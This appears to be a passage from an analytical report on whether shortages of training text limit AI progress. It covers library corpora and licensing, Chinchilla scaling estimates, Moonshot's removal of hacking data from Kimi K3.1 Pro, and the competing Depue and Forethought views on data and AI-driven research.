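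Lowry-Duda and colleagues measured how much old books differ from modern writing by having a small Qwen3 model predict their text. The model needed about 2.5 bits per byte for a typical seventeenth-century book, 1.4 for one from the mid-nineteenth century and 1.0 for one from the mid-twentieth. Bad scans account for some of the difference, since older books are harder for machines to read. But scan quality for English books is fairly steady over time, so most of the English trend is probably a real change in language.

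Old books also contain the prejudices of their time. The Polish models in *Wieszcz-XIX* reproduce them, and the terms of use warn about this. Langlais and colleagues trained a classifier to find toxic passages in several languages so they could filter them out. Heavy filtering is appropriate when the text is used to train a chatbot, but it would make the same text unsuitable for historical research.

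Despite these limits, library collections and openly licensed text give developers a corpus that others can inspect and that is less likely to disappear. Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that many developers had used, went offline after a legal complaint. The makers of GEITje, a Dutch model, withdrew it after complaints about its training data. Once a dataset or model is withdrawn, others can't repeat the work that relied on it.

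A text in the public domain in one country may still be under copyright in another. Suppose an author published a novel in 1925 and died in 1970. The novel is in the public domain in the United States, but in most of Europe, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, it stays protected until the end of 2040. Langlais and colleagues therefore also considered authors' lifespans where they couldn't rely on an established library's judgement.

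### The terms libraries set

Public domain books can still come with conditions. When Harvard first released its collection in June 2025, anyone could use the catalogue data freely, but to download the text, users had to accept a non-commercial licence and give their contact details. Cargnelutti and colleagues say they wanted this small obstacle to help them get to know their users. Under the licence, companies also couldn't use this copy in a commercial product without a separate agreement. The team held back the page images but offered to share them with researchers and other libraries. Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta are among the funders of the later, cleaned version.

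Other libraries set fewer conditions. The Library of Congress lets anyone download a selection of its digitised books in bulk, and the Internet Archive does the same for old books it scanned for HathiTrust's members. The Polish collection includes a record of each document's origin and a review of the rights for each source. Its author paid for the computing personally.

Norway's National Library could use recent books because the law allows such research and the publishers agreed. In return, the researchers promised not to release any model trained on the protected text. They had planned to publish the base corpus and the models trained on it because they believed existing agreements allowed this. After seeing the results, some publishers demanded that those agreements be reinterpreted. The researchers removed about a billion words of newspapers, trained new models on the remaining text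 and released those models instead. The new models performed about as well as the old ones.

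## Judging how far data limits capability growth

If data limits progress, more data should make models noticeably better, and a shortage should slow improvement. The Chinchilla formula estimates the gain from more data, and the past two years provide some evidence on whether a shortage slows improvement.

### How much more text would lower the loss

In the Chinchilla law, B/D^β is the penalty for training on too little text. The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, before rounding, are B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With 40 trillion unique tokens, a little more than the largest disclosed text corpus, and then with 300 trillion, the penalty is:

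410.7 ÷ (40 × 10^12)^0.2849 ≈ 0.055

410.7 ÷ (300 × 10^12)^0.2849 ≈ 0.031

So 7.5 times as much text lowers the loss by 0.024, just over 1% of the total.

Other fits imply an even smaller fall. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula. They got B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658, which halves the fall to 0.012. One of the Chinchilla researchers later confirmed that the original fitting software had stopped too early. With the new constants, the optimal ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size drops from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, so the formula now agrees with the rule of 20. A further refit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), using only the smaller runs, implies a fall of about 0.005.

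The table's last column shows how many times larger a 2-trillion-parameter model would have to be to get the same improvement without new text.

| Constants | Fall in loss | Equivalent increase in model size |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.024 | 460 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.012 | 6 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.005 | 2 times |

Training the same model on 300 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion takes 7.5 times the compute. Under either refit, a developer could reach the same loss with less compute by training a larger model, though that model would take more compute to run. Under the original constants, the missing text would be almost impossible to replace. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues deserve more weight than the original ones because they fit the same runs better. But no run used more than 500 billion tokens, so all three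 rows extrapolate to 600 times as much data as the largest run used.

### What average loss leaves out

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, raising the probability a model gives those tokens from 4% to 80% lowers its average loss by only ln(20) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.003.

Small gains in accuracy also have larger effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

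OpenAI's figures show that a small fall in pretraining loss can accompany a large gain in capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's pretraining losses and argued that they track the progress of AI. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that produced major new results in mathematics, a total fall of about 0.23. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026. At that rate, a fall of 0.024 would be about a year's progress. This comparison is rough because OpenAI measured the loss on its private code, while the Chinchilla constants come from general text.

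The formula also accounts for the quantity of data but not for what the data covers. It predicts the same fall in loss whether the extra 260 trillion tokens are ordinary web pages or the first detailed records of how accountants do their work.

### Capability since 2024

Developers have disclosed no text corpus larger than Qwen3's since April 2025, but models have kept improving. A common measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. Growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, sped up by 40% later that year.

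The index stayed on its faster trend in 2026 while OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its own trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's models improved faster than the index's trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in the two months before Claude Mythos Preview.

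This record counts against the strong claim that a shortage of text had already stalled AI by 2026, but it doesn't refute the forecasts of when text will run out. Villalobos and colleagues gave a median date of 2028 and expected progress to slow gradually after that. Forethought takes the intermediate view that limited text held back progress in 2025, but new methods such as reinforcement learning made up for it. A rising index is consistent with that view, because it doesn't show how much faster progress would have been with more text.

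The measures also lean towards fields with plenty of data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses four measures, one of them built entirely from mathematics tests. A lack of data on nursing or factory work could hold models back in those fields for years without affecting any of these scores.

### Separating the explanations

Reinforcement learning, better data, more compute and better algorithms could each explain the continued progress. Developers usually change all four between one model and the next, so comparing a new model with an old one reveals little about the cause. Comparisons that hold at least one of these factors fixed are more useful.

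One approach is to compare models with the same pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. o3 scored 149 with roughly the same loss, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Epoch AI estimates progress of 16.6 points a year on its own index, which seems to use a similar scale. At that rate, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about 16 months of progress. Lorica credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The rest could include better examples for fine-tuning and the extra computing that reasoning models use to answer each question.

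Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* makes the same comparison across 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He predicted each model's score on the Epoch index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models. Measuring the loss on web text instead of code made little difference.

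That result gives a rough estimate of how much a severe text shortage would slow progress. If pretraining stopped improving, later training would still deliver about half the current rate of progress, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov was studying a proposal to cap pretraining loss deliberately, but running out of useful text would have a similar effect. Progress may be slower than estimated if developers also run short of good tasks for reinforcement learning. Ivanov acknowledges that the estimate may not apply to the leading closed models.

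The timing of each company's speed-up also points to reinforcement learning as the cause. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no sign of speeding up that year and roughly doubled in late 2025. A sudden improvement in the public web should have helped both companies at about the same time. The gap fits better with a new method that OpenAI adopted first, although some people credit Anthropic's later speed-up to AI agents helping with research.

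In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with every combination of public corpora and public training recipes from six years to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Between 2019 and 2025, better corpora improved models as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have. Better recipes, including changes to model design, were equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. The newer corpora came from broader crawls and better filtering.

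The largest of these training runs used 10^19 operations, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is 50 million times that. A run of that size needs only about 6 billion tokens by the rule of 20, so none of the corpora could have run short. Patel and Han therefore measured the value of better text, not more text.

Their results can be combined with Epoch AI's estimate that training compute has grown fivefold a year. The table converts each source of progress into the extra compute that would have had the same effect.

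| Source of pretraining progress | Yearly growth | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 5.0 times | 72% |
| Better data | 1.5 times | 18% |
| Better recipes | 1.2 times | 10% |

This calculation is rough because savings measured in tiny models may be larger or smaller at full scale. It also understates the contribution of data. Under the Chinchilla rule, a developer who gets four times the compute trains on twice as much text, so a shortage threatens the half of compute's share that depended on having more text.

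### OpenAI's sudden improvement in 2026

Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. If a lack of text were already holding back pretraining, loss should be levelling off. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

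It is less clear why the fall sped up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fall should slow again once the company has caught up. Pachocki expects the fall to continue, and predicts further major abilities at a loss of about 0.70. The loss would take about five months to reach that level from 0.76 at the 2026 rate, and nearly three years at the earlier rate, so the next few models should help show which explanation is right.

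Neither account rules out a shortage of other kinds of text. The test measures how well a model predicts code, and developers can generate and check new code much more easily than they can obtain new history books.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI provided some of the most direct evidence of how much a particular kind of data can improve a model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to Kimi. As this training increased, the model became much better at breaking into software, although nobody had set out to teach it that.

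According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the skill to security material in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses more carefully selected data, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both before releasing the model's weights but kept the general coding tasks.

It then tested models trained with and without the removed data on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

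| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

Removing the security-specific data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without it, the released model still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points gained since K3, or about five sixths. Most of the improvement therefore came from other material, presumably the coding tasks.

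This is better evidence that skill carries over between fields than developers' purchases can provide. But hacking is close to programming, and coding skill may carry over much less to accounting or nursing. K3's original pretraining data also probably included plenty of public writing on security, which Moonshot didn't remove. The experiment therefore measures how much extra specialist data helps a model that already knows the subject, and is a poor guide to how a model would do in a field it has seen nothing about.

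An outside test supports the finding that much of the skill remained. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the two models on three new cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. The released version of Kimi performed about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June, although neither model completed the hardest range.

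### Why models are better at some fields than others

If coverage matters, models should be strongest where the data is richest. They are very good at programming and mathematics, which both have huge amounts of public material. Depue argues that current models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at software if they had the same coverage in those fields.

Public results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. DeepSeek-V4's larger model did far worse on local knowledge than on general exams, and publishers' text improved the Norwegian models. But code and mathematics are also easy to grade automatically, so developers can use reinforcement learning on them at low cost. A model might be weak at accounting because it has seen too few examples, because nobody has a good automatic grader for it, or both.

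Kimi K3 shows that the amount of public text can't fully explain what a model can do. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 came close to the leading models on popular tests but lagged well behind in mathematics and cybersecurity. Yet developers everywhere have access to much the same public writing on mathematics. About three months later, more training on the same base model had made Kimi strong at hacking, so its earlier weakness there came from a lack of further training rather than a lack of web pages.

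A better test would compare a field that has plenty of text but is hard to grade with one that has little text but is easy to grade. Law has millions of published judgments, but the quality of legal advice is hard to grade. A computer can immediately check programs written in a new programming language, even though almost no public code exists for it. If models improved faster at the new language than at legal advice, that would suggest that ease of grading matters more than the amount of text.

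### Depue's case that coverage sets the pace

Depue's July 2026 essay makes the strongest claim for the importance of data, arguing that society will automate work only as fast as developers can collect data about it. Depue starts from the idea that the internet was a one-time subsidy. People spent decades writing down what they knew for other reasons, and developers got the result almost free. That supply is running short, and so are hard tasks for reinforcement learning.

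Depue argues that today's methods are good enough to automate most valuable work, given the right data. Models fail mainly where records are private, expensive or missing. Better learning methods might reduce the amount of data needed, but no method can learn a company's undocumented procedures from a corpus that doesn't contain them. So the remaining obstacle is collecting data on every workflow and unusual case.

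The claim about missing procedures is the strongest part of the essay. Nobody can learn a bank's unwritten rule for approving loans by reading more encyclopaedias. But a new employee learns it within weeks from a few examples and some corrections. One reader similarly suggested models that learn inside a customer's systems without passing the data back to the developer. Such a model would still need access to the bank, but nobody would have to build a training corpus about banking procedures first.

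Depue argues that progress on learning from less data is slow and unpredictable, while the current approach already works. That is a reasonable basis for a company's spending plans but a weaker one for a forecast about the whole economy, because the forecast fails if just one of several research approaches succeeds.

The claim that today's methods are good enough also lacks a direct test. Such a test would train a model on a large, well-made collection of new examples in a field with little public data, then measure how close its skill in that field came to its skill at programming. Vendors and developers may have run such tests privately. Depue says that focused data collection put OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic ahead in cybersecurity, but gives no comparison that separates the effect of data from that of computing or research effort.

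Depue also argues that data becomes more valuable as a system approaches full automation. A dataset that lets a model do all of a job instead of 99% may be worth far more than one that takes it from 50% to 51%, because only the first removes the need for a person. This holds when one failure ruins the whole job. In many offices, though, software could do 99% of the work for a hundred clients and one employee could do the rest, which would make automating the last 1% much less urgent.

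### Forethought's case that data slows AI research without stopping it

Forethought considers a possible "software intelligence explosion," in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster. For the period before that, it agrees with Depue that data shortages are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs and could significantly delay the automation of AI research if skills learned through reinforcement learning don't carry over well.

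Once the automation has happened, Forethought doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter much. Software progress means getting the same ability from less compute and less data, and researchers can run thousands of experiments on the same corpus. Patel and Han's results complicate this, because most of the efficiency gains they measured came from better corpora. Forethought recognises this problem and treats it as a question of data quality.

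So far, developers have improved training data by filtering web pages or hiring specialists, which brings its quality closer to that of the best human experts' work. Forethought calls that level the human-quality ceiling. Beyond it, there are no better human examples to collect, so AI systems have to produce them. They could think about a problem for much longer than usual and then train on the result, or practise on tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check.

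This seems plausible for code and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer. It is much less certain for judgements such as which research direction to pursue, since the results may take months and depend partly on luck. Forethought itself notes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, and that if progress there hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

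New methods create another problem, which Forethought calls a paradigm tax. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, from millions of articles, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invented a replacement, the only writing about it would be the system's own notes. Current models usually need many varied examples to learn a technique that a person could learn from one good paper, so they might become worse at AI research just after making an important discovery.

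The AI systems could write those examples themselves, though this would take time and compute. Results on synthetic data suggest that this can work, but that rewriting existing material works better than writing from scratch. At first, there would be very little material on a new method to rewrite.

Forethought's central claim is that these data problems lengthen every stage of progress by about the same proportion, so they don't stop progress from accelerating. A simple model shows how much this conclusion depends on the proportion being the same at every stage. The table uses invented numbers throughout. It assumes that the first stage would take 12 months without data problems and that each later stage would take 70% as long as the one before.

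| Stage | No data problem | Always 1.5 times as long | Delay grows 1.5-fold at each stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |

Progress still accelerates if the delay stays constant, as Forethought argues, but it slows down if the delay grows. The delay might grow if each discovery were harder to check than the last, or if each new method relied on several earlier ones that few people had written about. It might shrink if the AI systems became better at learning from a few examples. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant delay but no measurements, so this step most needs evidence.

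Forethought argues that systems trained mainly for AI research would learn all the other jobs in the economy by inventing much better learning algorithms, which would then work on other subjects. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained to play chess can't play Go. The Transformer spread from text to images and sound, and human brains evolved for hunting but can learn physics.

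AlphaZero and the Transformer show that a learning algorithm can carry over to new fields, but both had huge numbers of games or examples to learn from when they did so. Of the three examples, only human learning supports the stronger claim that an algorithm can carry over and need only a little data.

If such an algorithm existed, collecting the data might be quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would give more than 300 years of experience per job. Companies might refuse to share what makes them competitive, but an AI developer could offer to train a private model for each one. Forethought expects competition to push reluctant companies into such deals. This argument is more convincing for software firms than for hospitals and government departments, which face less competition and have stronger legal duties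 to protect their records.

### What each side predicts

Much of the disagreement is about how soon models will learn new work from as few examples as people need. Depue advises planning as if they won't, while Forethought expects AI-driven research to solve the problem. Their main predictions are specific enough to check.

| Question | Depue | Forethought |
|---|---|---|
| How much will developers spend on data? | Over $100 billion a year by 2030 | No figure |
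| Will the leading models have different strengths? | Increasingly, as their data becomes more private | No forecast |
| How much could data problems slow AI-driven research? | No figure | It would be surprising if they more than doubled the time |
| How quickly will AI automate other work? | As fast as developers collect data about it | Most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion |

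Spending on data doesn't by itself show whether data limits capability growth. Developers might spend $100 billion on data because it limits progress, or because they have plenty of money and few good ideas for using it. Differences in models' strengths would also be ambiguous evidence, since they could come from companies' goals as well as their data.

The number of examples a model needs to learn a new skill would be a better measure. Each year, researchers could invent a small programming language that no model has seen, give new models 10, 100 and 1,000 worked examples, and record how many each model needs to match a competent programmer. A steady fall would favour Forethought's view of learning, especially if the models also needed fewer examples to learn bookkeeping or laboratory work. If the number stayed high while skill kept rising in fields where developers had bought data, that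 would favour Depue's account.

Researchers can look for the paradigm tax in a similar way, before any AI system invents a replacement for the Transformer. They could ask a model to improve two equally difficult programs, one using a method with thousands of public tutorials and the other using a method described in a single recent paper. If Forethought's argument is right, current models should do clearly worse on the second program, and the gap should close as they get better at learning from a few examples.
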